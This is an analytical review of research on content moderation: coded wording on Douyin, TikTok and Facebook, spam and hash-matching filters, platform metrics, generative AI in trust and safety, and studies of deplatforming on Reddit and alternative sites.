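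Commercial word-checkers help to spread such beliefs. Creators paste in a script, and the software marks words that might cause trouble. Zhao restored the original wording in a random 5% of the captions and ran those captions through two of these products, Cizhua and Check51. Together, the two products flagged only 61 (35.7%) of the 171 words that creators had altered. Most of the flags they raised (947 from Cizhua and 3,116 from Check51) were on words that creators had left alone.

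Zhao used the checkers as a stand-in for creators' beliefs, but these results suggest they are a poor one. The results don't show that creators were wrong about Douyin, because the checkers aren't Douyin's filter either, and Zhao had no data on what Douyin removed or demoted.

### Less disguise in videos with advertisements

Zhao expected creators to alter more words in videos that contained a paid advertisement, since they would have more to lose. But in a regression covering 142,036 videos from 70 channels, the alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with an embedded ad, with caption length, followers and likes held constant. For the 189 most frequently altered terms, it was 3.11 points lower. The paper's text describes this second result as an increase, but the coefficient in the regression table is −3.109, with a standard error of 0.735, and a negative sign also fits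 the paper's summary.

In videos with ads, creators altered 1.3% of words about the police, against 3.3% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. For words about killing, the rates were 3.6% and 6.5%. Only a few topics had a higher rate in videos with ads, among them "most" and similar words (3.0% against 2.2%). Zhao attributes this pattern to creators following the platform's explicit warnings about advertising and relaxing about everything else. The higher rate for "most" fits this explanation, because advertising law applies to videos with ads. But Douyin also warns sellers about medical claims, and the rate for medical words was almost the same in both groups (0.96% against 0.91%).

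These breakdowns are tentative, because only 498 videos, from 26 channels, had ads, and the table's figures for all videos don't match the main topic table. Zhao also found no significant change in a channel's habits after its first ad. Sponsors may want captions that viewers can read. Whatever the reason, the result fits poorly with the theory that creators disguise more whenever more money is at stake, and with the 40-cent calculation above.

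The dataset suggests two more reasons for caution when using algospeak to judge a filter. First, creators who don't want to edit a separate version for each platform will write for the strictest one, so an altered caption on YouTube may reflect Douyin's rules. Second, the dictionary contains hardly any disguised references to Xi Jinping or to LGBTQ subjects. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects altogether because the penalties are too severe. If so, a count of altered words misses the effect of the strongest restrictions.

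### Testing the platforms' denials

*The words you can't say on the internet* (BBC News, 2025) reports that YouTube, Meta and TikTok all deny having lists of banned words. TikTok's denial is hard to reconcile with its filing to California's attorney general, which includes keywords among the signals its systems examine, or with its announced block on searches for "skinnytok". The denial could still be narrowly true if a listed word only triggers a closer check, but a creator whose video fails after such a check can't distinguish this from a ban on the word.

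The companies also say that they suppress posts only for violating published guidelines, and that they always notify the user. But some of their policies also apply to posts that don't violate the guidelines. *The need for greater transparency in the moderation of borderline terrorist and violent extremist content* describes policies that Meta and YouTube announced in 2018 and 2019 on "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the rules without doing so. According to the Oversight Board, when Meta puts a warning screen over a permitted post, it also stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the account.

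Past conduct gives users more reason to believe that platforms sometimes hide permitted posts, though any particular rumour may still be false. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people they considered ugly, poor or disabled, and by LGBTQ+ users. TikTok said this was a blunt measure against bullying that it no longer used. Meta openly limited the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025.

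During the 2025 protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" because they thought platforms were hiding news of the demonstrations. That rumour appears to have been false. The linguist Adam Aleksic told his followers that there was no evidence for it and that TikTok generally allows protest coverage. He argued that viewers engaged with the festival videos because they enjoyed being in on the joke, which made those videos more popular than ordinary ones about the protests. People then took that popularity as proof that the plain videos had been suppressed, so a code word can seem to evade a filter even when the original wording was not being filtered.

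The comedian Alex Pearlman has a stronger case for changing his wording. He told BBC News that TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day and rejected his appeals, while the same videos stayed up on Instagram and YouTube. He then started calling Epstein "the Island Man", but lost viewers who didn't know whom he meant. TikTok didn't comment on the removals, which show that something in the videos triggered enforcement, but not that it was Epstein's name.

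A proper test would involve posting many pairs of videos that differ only in whether a sensitive word is written plainly or altered, using similar accounts and a random order, and comparing removals and views. Neither the interviews nor Zhao's captions can replace that comparison. "Unalive" may have lasted because the software doesn't recognize it, or because TikTok recognizes it and permits most of the videos that use it, so its survival doesn't settle the matter either.

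Douyin has published guidance and denied rumours, but creators keep altering their captions. Zhao blames a lack of trust. Another reason is probably that changing a letter takes so little effort that a denial has to be almost completely convincing before plain wording becomes the safer choice. Clearer rules should still help in principle. In the model by Shao and colleagues, people who can't see a classifier make changes that do them no good, and much of the altering in the captions Zhao studied may be just as useless. Zhao recommends more transparency for the same reason.

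### How harmless disguise protects harmful posts

Users may use algospeak simply because they believe a filter targets certain words, so the amount of it on a platform doesn't measure how much harm is there or how badly the filter is failing. Suppose users write 10,000 posts on a sensitive subject, of which 100 break the rules, and 60 of those 100 contain an altered word. If 1% of the 9,900 permitted posts also contain one, the total is 159 posts. If a rumour then raises the share among permitted posts to 10%, the total rises to 1,050, although only 60 of those posts are harmful, as before, and the filter hasn't changed.

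The rumour also makes a broader filter less accurate, because an altered spelling, once useful evidence of bad intent, is now mostly a sign that someone is nervous about moderation. Before the rumour, a platform that blocked every post with an altered word would have removed 60 violations and 99 permitted posts, so 38% of its removals would have been correct. Afterwards, it would remove the same 60 violations and 990 permitted posts, so fewer than 6% of its removals would be correct.

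Harmless use of code words helps harmful posters in another way. Fillies and colleagues found that code words work poorly on readers who haven't seen them before, but the public learns many of them from thousands of jokes, news clips and health videos, and organised groups can then use them too. The platform can't block those words outright without also removing the jokes, news and health advice.

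If a platform blocks permitted posts, it confirms users' fear that this would happen. People who lose those posts invent new spellings, others copy the spellings as a precaution, and the next broad block removes even more lawful speech.

A platform can avoid part of this problem by using software to restore the ordinary spelling of altered words before judging the whole post, so that the spelling itself no longer counts against anyone. But a sex educator who writes "seggs" to escape a filter that misclassifies education as pornography would no longer escape it. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the filter classifies sex education correctly.

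## Case reports and what moderation teams learned

Neo-Nazis on TikTok and anti-vaccine organisers on Facebook have disguised posts that break the rules, unlike most of the people in the last section, whose posts followed them. Members of each group have often worked together, agreeing on codes, keeping spare accounts and teaching newcomers.

### Far-right accounts on TikTok

In January 2025 the Daily Mail posted a TikTok video of Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's inauguration, including a gesture that many people compared to a Nazi salute. Within days the video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe sorted comments on the video by hand for *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, which the extremism research network VOX-Pol published in November 2025. They found numbers, emoji and historical references that stood for Nazi slogans. The best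 known is 88, which means "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Some commenters explained to others how to use the codes correctly, so people who came to watch a news clip could learn them from the comments.

Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe don't say how many comments they read, what share contained codes, or what TikTok did. Other commenters wrote the slogans out in full, and some had Hitler as their profile photo, so commenters may not have needed the codes to get past a filter.

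*NazTok* (Doctor, Fiennes and O'Connor, 2024) is a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism. To test how TikTok responded to complaints, the researchers started from one openly Nazi account and followed its connections until they had a list of 200 accounts. They then reported 50 accounts. A day later all 50 were still active, and TikTok had answered every report with "no violation". It had banned 15 after two weeks and a total of 23 after a month, by which time those 23 had at least two million views.

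Much of the organising took place on the messaging app Telegram. One channel urged its more than 12,000 subscribers to flood TikTok with reactions to a neo-Nazi film. TikTok had banned one user at least four times, and each time the user announced the replacement account on Telegram. Another user advertised a backup account after receiving a final warning. TikTok soon banned the original account, but the new one reached nearly 100,000 views in three days.

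A source familiar with TikTok's operations told Spectrum News (2024) that the company removed 88% of videos that violated its safety and civility policies within 24 hours. This figure and the findings of Doctor and colleagues can both be true, because TikTok can only time the removal of videos it has identified as violations, while the researchers looked for accounts that were still online.

Music lets users signal an ideology without writing anything. TikTok users can copy the sound from someone else's video with one tap, and the app lists all the videos that share it. Geboers and Bösch (2025), in *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, studied German posts that used the opening of a song about killing people of Turkish descent. The opening has no words, so software finds no hateful lyrics, but insiders know what comes next. They identified 65 posts that added only ambiguous images and 38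 that also contained written hate. They sorted posts using a second song, whose racist lyrics are audible, in the same way. They collected the posts in late August 2024 and checked twice whether they were still online.

| Type of post | Online in October | Online in December |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wordless opening, ambiguous images | 85% | 75% |
| Wordless opening, written hate | 66% | 53% |
| Racist lyrics, all posts | 89% | 86% |
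| Racist lyrics, written hate | 65% | 59% |

Posts disappeared more often when they contained written hate, but audible lyrics seem to have made little difference. The samples are small, so the gap of about 23 percentage points for the first song in December is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from 4 to 42 points.

When a post disappears from TikTok, either the company or the user may have deleted it. TikTok publishes reasons for its removals under European Union law, but without identifiers that would let researchers match them to posts. TikTok may also have limited the reach of a post that stays online. Geboers and Bösch note that songs with hateful lyrics are ineligible for the For You feed, although people can still find them by searching.

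Stricter action against the coded images would affect many people who don't know the code. One recurring image showed an East German make of motorbike that had appeared on a poster for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. In a related sample of 36 accounts that set motorbike pictures to another far-right song, only three were clearly fascist. The rest may have liked motorbikes and chosen a popular song.

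### Antisemitic slang that left 4chan

Some coded words spread well beyond the people who coined them. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, ISD, August 2026) traces several terms from 4chan, an anonymous message board, to larger platforms. It uses about 305,000 antisemitic posts from more than 15 platforms and forums, collected between September 2025 and March 2026. Benzoni's team searched for roughly 1,000 keywords and used a language model to decide which matches were antisemitic.

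About a quarter of the posts came from 4chan, but the team kept only 20% of what it had collected there because of export limits. Benzoni estimates the board's real share at closer to 60%. That estimate is rough because platforms also give researchers very different amounts of data.

Openly abusive compound words mostly stayed on 4chan, since nobody could pass them off as harmless. "Goyslop" spread much further. "Goy" is a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, and the term began with a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites use processed food to weaken everyone else. People active on both 4chan and X brought such words to X, and others repeated them without the original context. Health and wellness creators then began using "goyslop" as an insult for junk food. One of them used it in 37 videos in six months, and one post drew 205,000 engagements.

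By then, some users still used the word to refer to the conspiracy theory, while others used it only to sneer at fast food or bad television. Removing every use would catch both groups, while ignoring the word would leave up a slur that posters can easily deny. Benzoni doesn't report what any of the platforms did about it.

He argues that word lists can't keep up, and that newer classifiers that compare meanings also fail because the term appears in ordinary talk about food. His own data give the first point some support. Only 30–50% of keyword matches were relevant, so a platform that deleted every match would have removed one to just over two other posts for each antisemitic one. The second point is plausible, but the article doesn't test such a classifier.

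The results from Benzoni's team also suggest that detection is more feasible than he implies. The team's language model scored an F1 of 0.87 against posts that people had labelled, which is high for this kind of task. A current word list followed by a model that analyzes the whole post can evidently find a lot of coded antisemitism. This method can't find a word that isn't on the list yet, so Benzoni proposes watching for old forum slang that suddenly becomes common on large platforms.

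### Vaccine groups on Facebook

In 2019 Facebook changed its algorithms to limit the spread of anti-vaccine posts and groups. That autumn, for *Vaccine information seeking and sharing*, Koltai (2020) interviewed 15 members of such groups and collected about 600 posts from 20 groups. The members knew about the new policies and copied each other's ways around them. Membership kept growing as they respelled "vaccine", shared screenshots instead of links, and renamed groups with phrases such as "health freedom".

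Facebook then moved from demotion to removal. In December 2020 it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccines in general. By July 2021, some groups had renamed themselves "Dance Party" or "Dinner Party" and were giving members a key to the matching code words, according to an NBC News report quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2021). The largest had more than 40,000 followers, and its backup had more than 20,000.

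One of the NBC reporters, Ben Collins, wrote that Facebook couldn't report on these members because it didn't know the group existed. Gruber thought the codes were so transparent that Facebook almost certainly knew, and that it tolerated them because the groups kept people active on the site. Neither offered proof, and the group's survival fits both explanations, but better detection would have helped only if Facebook didn't already know about the group.

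Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, wrote in *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* (2021) that the company had removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to 12 prominent anti-vaccine figures. But some groups came back, including one with over 21,000 members that Media Matters found active again after a reported takedown. Its backup group had already gained more than 11,000 members, and a moderator there was reminding them to use code words.

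The BBC's *Anti-vax groups use carrot emojis to hide Facebook posts* described several groups that used a carrot emoji in place of the word "vaccine". Meta removed the groups after the BBC alerted it. National Technology News' *Facebook 'anti-vax' groups use carrot emoji to ‘evade moderation’* quotes the rules of a group with 250,000 members, which told people to "use code words for everything".

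The best evidence on Facebook's policy as a whole comes from Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*. Just before the removals began in November 2020, they listed 114 anti-vaccine pages and 92 anti-vaccine groups, along with 102 pages and eight groups that supported vaccination. They used the previous year's trends to project how many posts and reactions each type would have had without the policy, then compared those projections with the actual numbers up to February 2022.

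By the end, Facebook had removed 37 of the anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the groups. Posts fell to 49% of the number projected from the earlier trend on the pages, and to 32% in the groups. Engagement, which counts shares, comments, likes and other reactions, did not clearly fall. In the groups it was 33% above the projection, so the average remaining post drew about four times as much engagement as projected (1.33 / 0.32 ≈ 4.2).

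That result is weaker evidence against the removals than it seems, partly because vaccines became a much bigger subject once people could get them. Engagement in the pro-vaccine groups was also slightly above its projection, and the rise in the anti-vaccine groups was no longer statistically significant when compared with them. For anti-vaccine pages, the 95% interval runs from 28% to 190% of the projected engagement, which is consistent with either a steep fall or a near doubling. The study shows that halving the number of posts doesn't guarantee a similar fall in attention, but not that the removals had no effect on it.

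Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's design, which offers several routes to the same material through pages, groups and the main feed. When Facebook removed one page, its followers could still find similar posts through another page, a discussion group or a friend's share. About 12 pro-vaccine pages and three pro-vaccine groups also disappeared, so a policy on vaccine content can affect the people it is meant to help.

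### Why cases don't give a rate

Suppose an investigator finds 50 groups that use code words. If Facebook has already removed 50 others, half of all such groups have escaped. If it has removed 4,950 others, only 1% have. The investigator would find the same 50 groups either way and could write the same article.

The usual search methods make this worse. Doctor and colleagues moved from one surviving account to others connected with it, which maps a network well but can't reveal accounts that TikTok had already banned. Investigators also miss codes they don't know, so their totals understate how many posts escape, even though their examples make filters look weaker than they are. To estimate how often filters catch violations, researchers need posts chosen without regard to whether a filter caught them. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and found that the platform's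 system had caught 12% of the violations. Nobody has published a similar figure for coded extremism on TikTok or coded vaccine claims on Facebook, and a random sample would have to be very large to contain enough of either.

### From checking words to checking accounts

Moderation teams first responded to disguised posts by adding new spellings to word lists, training classifiers on recent examples, and building software to read text inside images. In 2018 Facebook described one such system, Rosetta, which extracted text from more than a billion images and video frames a day.

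Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes how users evaded moderation by misspelling slurs, putting text into images and adopting coded language "that shifted weekly". Its author worked on AI safety in Meta's generative AI team before joining Forum AI, a company that evaluates language models' answers. According to the author, signals based on content were easy to game, expensive to maintain and always out of date.

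Teams therefore came to rely more on behavioural signals. A misinformation classifier might give little weight to a post's text and rely instead on how fast and in what pattern people reshared it. Coordinated accounts tend to share the same post within a short time, and rewording the post doesn't change that. The author adds that decisions based on these signals were easier to defend, because the company could object to how people were spreading something without judging what they said. This is one practitioner's recollection and includes no error rates, but it fits the theory that a filter lasts longer when it uses features that are hard to change.

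The Nazi accounts on TikTok left plenty of evidence that they were connected. Dozens had nearly identical usernames, profile photos and follower counts. One account followed 10,000 others, the maximum TikTok allows. TikTok also limits accounts to 200 new follows a day, so this took at least 50 days. Doctor and colleagues think TikTok missed the connections because it judged accounts and videos one at a time.

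Behavioural signals can be wrong too. Fans of a band and volunteers for a charity also share the same post at the same time, and many of the accounts that boosted Nazi videos were run by real people acting on a request, not automated. The signals depend on many people interacting in public, so they are weak in a small private group and mostly absent when one person talks to a chatbot.

Account penalties do little to deter someone who keeps a backup account. Doctor and colleagues found that final warnings even helped some users by giving them time to send their followers to their backup account before the ban. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts in January 2021 reduced activity among the vaccine-sceptical accounts it targeted. But posts from those accounts and from politically similar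 ones spread more widely afterwards.

Platforms can also limit recommendations, which gives users less feedback than a removal does, but they don't always do so when they say they will. Facebook said it would stop recommending anti-vaccine groups, but The Markup (2021) reported that it hadn't, and that a "Related Pages" box led from one page of vaccine misinformation to others. On TikTok, Doctor and colleagues opened a new account, viewed ten videos and ten profiles from the Nazi network, and received a Nazi propaganda video within the next three recommendations.

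### Why spam filters and image matching lasted

Email providers have fought spam for decades, and most people with a large provider now see little of it. Google has said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Like all such figures, this one can't include spam that no one noticed, but few users would say that filtering has failed.

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game got past the filter by changing words, but modern email providers also check who is sending the message. The owner of a domain such as example.com uses a standard called SPF to publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The sending server uses another standard, DKIM, to add a cryptographic signature. A third, DMARC, lets the owner tell receiving providers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Spammers can still register a domain and authenticate it properly, but the provider can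 then trace the spam to that domain.

Email authentication lets providers keep a reputation for each sender. When recipients mark messages as spam, the provider trusts the sender's domain and servers less, and organisations such as Spamhaus share lists of known offenders. Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, and Google tells them never to let the share of messages reported as spam reach 0.3%, or 300 complaints per 100,000 messages. Rewording an advertisement doesn't help the sender much, because recipients still recognise it and report it.

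Those complaints are the main difference from the Facebook groups. People who receive spam don't want it, so they report it, and each report helps the filter. Members of "Dance Party" wanted the posts and had no reason to report them. Spammers also depend on volume because only a tiny share of recipients buy anything. A new domain with no reputation can't send a million messages without attracting attention, but someone who posts a coded joke for 500 followers doesn't need that volume.

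Platforms detect known images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with perceptual hashes of those images, using tools such as PhotoDNA. This method has lasted because a limited number of images, several hundred thousand by one estimate, circulated again and again (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*). In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children shares the hashes between companies, so an image that one platform has identified is easier for the others to catch.

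An offender can't replace such an image with a code word, because other offenders want the image itself. The rule is also unusually clear. This material is illegal in all but about ten countries, and moderators rarely need to weigh context when an upload matches a confirmed image, so platforms can act on matches automatically with little risk of blocking legitimate content.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a similar shared database for extremist material. In early 2024 it held over 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, an average of between five and six each. The results are less complete. Doctor and colleagues found distorted but recognisable footage of the Christchurch attack on TikTok five years after platforms first tried to remove it. Context also matters more for extremist material, since a news report may contain the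 same clip as a video that celebrates the killer.

Kelley and colleagues warn that generative AI undermines matching against known files, which has been so effective against abuse images, because offenders can now produce unlimited new images. Some of these show real victims of past abuse. Platforms then have to rely on classifiers, which make more mistakes than matching does.

### What the platforms' figures count

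Platforms often answer criticism with their "proactive rate". Meta defines it as the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before users reported it:

proactive rate = violations found before a report / all violations acted on

The proactive rate leaves out violations that nobody found. Suppose a platform has 1,000 violating posts. Its software finds 190, users report another 10, and 800 stay up. The proactive rate is 190/200, or 95%, although the platform has caught only 20% of the violations. If users stopped reporting, the rate would rise to 100% and 10 more posts would stay up. A closed group whose members never report posts can therefore raise the rate.

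Prevalence is based on sampled views, so it can include posts that the filter missed. Facebook first published it for hate speech in late 2020. Culliford reported in *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views* that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views included hate speech. Of the hate speech it acted on, the company had found about 95% before anyone reported it. Because that percentage covers only hate speech Facebook acted on, it doesn't show how much of all hate speech the company caught.

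The two measures can also move separately. Social Media Today reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20% over three quarters, and inferred that users were seeing more violations. That may be true, but when a platform raises its removal threshold, as Meta announced in January 2025, software should find a smaller share whatever happens to the total. Prevalence is the better guide to what users see, and Meta described it as consistent for the first half of 2026.

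A steady average can still hide changes in a small community. If coded vaccine posts account for one in 50,000 views, a sample of 100,000 views would include about two views of them. That is too few to show reliably whether that share had doubled, even if reviewers recognised every code.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has begun to deploy more advanced AI systems in enforcement and now also uses AI to help estimate prevalence, with results due in its next reports. This could improve the estimate if the new systems recognize slang that reviewers miss. But if similar models do both jobs, both may miss the same code word, and successful evasion would then make prevalence look low. Meta could check for this by having specialists in particular communities independently label part of the sample.

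According to Meta (2026), Facebook took action against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, Meta's estimate of fake accounts rose from about 4% of daily active people to 5%. Meta may have caught more fake accounts because people were creating more, so the increase in removals isn't by itself evidence that its filters had improved.

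### Generative AI helps both sides

Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, held day-long workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants in all five fields said that generative AI was helping both the people who post harmful material and the people who try to stop it.

Generative AI lets evaders make new versions of their content easily. Participants described propaganda in many languages at once, extremist messages in the cloned voices of celebrities, and image generators that hide fragments of terrorist propaganda in landscapes, where followers recognise them but moderation software doesn't. Extremists also use generative AI to make entertaining memes that many people share without knowing what they mean. These memes add to the problem posed by the motorbike pictures, because an account that shares one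 may belong to a recruiter or to someone who found it funny.

Moderators can use the same models to sort posts, produce training examples of rare violations, and review posts in languages none of their staff speak. Automated sorting can also spare people from looking at the most disturbing images. But some safeguards hinder this work. For example, a model that refuses every request involving children is useless to a child-safety team, which may turn to an open-weight model instead.

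The specialists' expectations varied by field. Child safety specialists feared that a flood of new images would overwhelm a system built around known ones. Scam specialists expected both sides to improve at a similar pace, as they had before. Election specialists thought attackers already had the advantage, so AI might change less than people feared. The workshops ran from March 2024 to January 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so these views are better evidence of how the work differs between fields than of what AI can do now.

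Several participants worried about how automation would affect human moderators. If software handles the obvious cases, people are left with coded language and jokes that depend on context. One hate-speech specialist feared that executives would see expensive staff puzzling over posts that look harmless, conclude that the software was doing the important work, and dismiss the people who could still understand the coded language. Another participant pointed out that new moderators learn from easy cases, which also help a team agree on its limits.

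## Whether banned communities and their harms move elsewhere

Deplatforming means banning an account or a whole community from a platform. Banned users can return to the same platform, as the neo-Nazis on TikTok did with backup accounts, or continue the same activity on another one. If they post as much there and reach as many readers, the ban has moved the harm without reducing it. Most of the evidence comes from Reddit and Twitter, which for years let outsiders collect public posts in bulk.

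### How researchers estimate the effect of a ban

A simple count before and after a ban can mislead, because something else may have changed at the same time. In July 2015, weeks after Reddit began closing hateful forums, it fired a popular employee, and 2,278 forums shut down in protest. Posting then fell even among people who had nothing to do with the bans.

Researchers therefore look for similar users whom the ban didn't affect, and subtract the change in that group from the change among the banned forum's members. Suppose the members cut their use of hateful words from 50 per 10,000 to 10, while the comparison group goes from 20 to 15. The estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 35 per 10,000, not 40. To use this method, called difference-in-differences, researchers have to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Without a good comparison group,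 they can project the earlier trend forward, as in the study of Facebook's vaccine policy, but they have to assume the trend would have continued.

Neither method shows who moved. Joining a new site takes effort, so the most committed members are the most likely to move. Averages per person can then rise even if nobody's behaviour has changed, as with Instagram's respelled hashtags. The people who stay behind are also unusual, since those who cared most about the banned forum may have left. To separate changes in behaviour from changes in who is posting, researchers often look for the same username on both sites. This misses anyone who picked a new name, and it may count two strangers with the same name as one person.

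### Members who stayed on Reddit

In 2015 Reddit closed several of its user-run forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people and had over 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied 22,211 regular posters from r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 from r/CoonTown. They matched each with a user of other forums who had a similar account age, reputation score and number of posts.

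After the bans, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate posters stopped using Reddit, compared with 10% of the matched users in the comparison group. For r/CoonTown, 19% of posters stopped, compared with 16% of matched users. Those who stayed posted about as much as the comparison group did.

To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to identify the 100 terms most characteristic of each forum, then kept only those that people used mainly to express hatred (18 for one forum and 23 for the other). Use of these terms fell by 91% among the remaining r/fatpeoplehate members and by 81% among those from r/CoonTown, relative to the comparison group. With the full lists of 100 terms, the declines were 82% and 59%.

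Former members of the banned forums r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown didn't take their hate speech to other parts of Reddit, at least as measured by hateful words. Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified 1,201 forums where posting by former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled, and 275 where posting by former r/CoonTown members did. The use of hateful words didn't rise significantly in these forums, either among the arrivals or among the existing users. People also created copies of the banned forums, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

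The falls of 81% and 91% overstate how much people changed, because the earlier totals include posts in the banned forums themselves. If someone wrote 100 hateful words a month in r/fatpeoplehate and ten elsewhere, closing the forum would cut their total by 91% even if they kept writing ten elsewhere. The figures still show that members didn't resume most of their old activity elsewhere on Reddit. The word lists also came from posts written before the bans, so a member who switched to new code words would be counted as using less hate speech.

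In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) avoid the first of these problems by leaving out every comment made in a banned forum. They studied the effects of Reddit's June 2020 change to its rules on hateful content, when it closed about 2,000 forums but left the members' accounts open. Their data cover nearly all public comments on Reddit that year, including those of about 189,000 people who had commented in the larger banned forums between January and March.

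After the ban, people who had used the banned forums used about 20% fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit. Most of the drop remained when Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared them with other users in the same discussion, so a move to politer forums doesn't explain most of it. The drop took about ten weeks to reach its full size. One explanation the researchers favour is that people had brought habits from the banned forums into other conversations and gradually lost them.

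Members of the banned forums didn't leave Reddit at a higher rate than other users, and the most committed ones commented more in other forums than before. This increase is 10% in the paper's introduction but about 5% in its results. The increase came from users of banned left-wing forums, while the fall in slurs came mainly from users of banned right-wing ones. Former members replied to each other more often for only about a week, which suggests that they didn't regroup elsewhere on Reddit. The dictionary of slurs includes common respellings but would miss new ones, so some of the 20% fall could be due to users disguising slurs.

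Both studies show that closing a forum can improve the rest of the platform, but they can't show what former members did on other sites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a Reddit imitation with very little moderation, and thought the bans probably hadn't made the internet as a whole less hateful.

### Two communities that built their own sites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities from Reddit to websites their own leaders had set up. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017, and its members moved to incels.co. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, from posting, and they moved to thedonald.win. The researchers collected 6.4 million posts from the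 120 days before and after each move. They fitted a trend line to each period, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the move because people were still settling in.

The table shows where the two lines stand on the day of the move.

| Per day | r/The_Donald before | After | Change | r/Incels before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts | 26,650 | 12,234 | −54% | 4,840 | 2,189 | −55% |
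| Active users | 7,593 | 2,819 | −63% | 960 | 183 | −81% |
| Newcomers | 215 | 137 | −36% | 225 | 10 | −96% |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead divide each drop by the average for the whole period before the move. Some of the drops for r/Incels therefore exceed 100%, because that forum was growing and had far more users on its last day than on an average day. r/The_Donald may have lost a smaller share of its newcomers because Reddit had hidden it from search results and the front page eight months earlier.

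The fall in posts looks much smaller over the full four months. The Trump supporters wrote 2.95 million posts in the 120 days before the move and 2.67 million in the 120 days after it, a fall of 10%. The incel community wrote 358,000 before and 411,000 after, an increase of 15%. But the number of people posting fell by 52% among the Trump supporters and by 87% in the incel community.

The two sets of figures are compatible. r/Incels had been growing quickly, so even though the new site matched its earlier total, it was still well below the level that growth predicted. On thedonald.win, posting recovered sharply around the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, but the site shows no significant growth if the weeks after his death are excluded. The study is good evidence that moving made both communities lose members and momentum, but weaker evidence that it reduced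 the amount of material for long.

Active users made about one more post per day on thedonald.win and seven more on incels.co. To find out whether the move had made people more active, the researchers matched usernames between Reddit and the new sites, finding 8,651 matches for the Trump community and 286 for the incel community. The new sites had attracted people who already posted a lot. The matched Trump supporters had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit, compared with 37 for all members, and the matched incels had averaged 320, compared with 20.

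These people typically posted less after they moved. For the average matched user, the number of posts after the move was about 57% of the number before among the Trump supporters, and 69% among the incels. The most active quarter of users fell to about 25% of their earlier level, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. Part of that contrast is probably a statistical artefact, because users who happened to be unusually active before the move were likely to slow down anyway, and someone with a single post on Reddit could only be matched by posting at least once on the new site.

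Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also looked for signs of radicalisation. They ran Perspective, the toxicity classifier, on posts that mentioned each community's usual targets, such as leftists for the Trump supporters and women for the incels. They counted hostile words and the pronouns "we" and "they", which can indicate that a group is uniting against outsiders.

On thedonald.win, the share of such posts that Perspective rated as toxic jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. It then declined so slowly that reversing the jump would have taken more than five months. The matched users' own share of toxic posts also rose by about 32%, their use of "we" by 20%, and their use of "they" and of hostile words by 8% each. The 32% figure covers only people who wrote at least one toxic post both before and after the move, so it is weak evidence about members who were never abusive.

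For the incels, the corresponding rise in toxicity was 10% and not statistically significant. Their use of hostile words also rose 10%, which was statistically significant, but most other measures didn't clearly change. A second analysis of the same people found an immediate drop in toxicity. Both communities mentioned their usual targets less often after moving.

The rise in the share of toxic posts on thedonald.win may mean that the ban made people angrier. It may also mean that members published things they had previously kept to themselves, since Reddit's rules no longer applied there. In the second case, the ban would have revealed hostility that already existed.

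### Suspended Twitter users on Gab and Gettr

Gab and Gettr are social networks that attract people on the far right, partly because they remove less content than Twitter did. The main studies of the two sites seem to have conflicting findings about what suspended Twitter users do there.

*Banned* (Mitts, 2021) tracked about 30,000 people who had the same username on Twitter and Gab. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021, and 745 of those were active on Gab during the study. Mitts trained classifiers to recognise hatred of various groups and combined the results into an index from 0 to 10. The average score of the suspended users' Gab posts was 17% higher in the 90 days after a suspension than before it.

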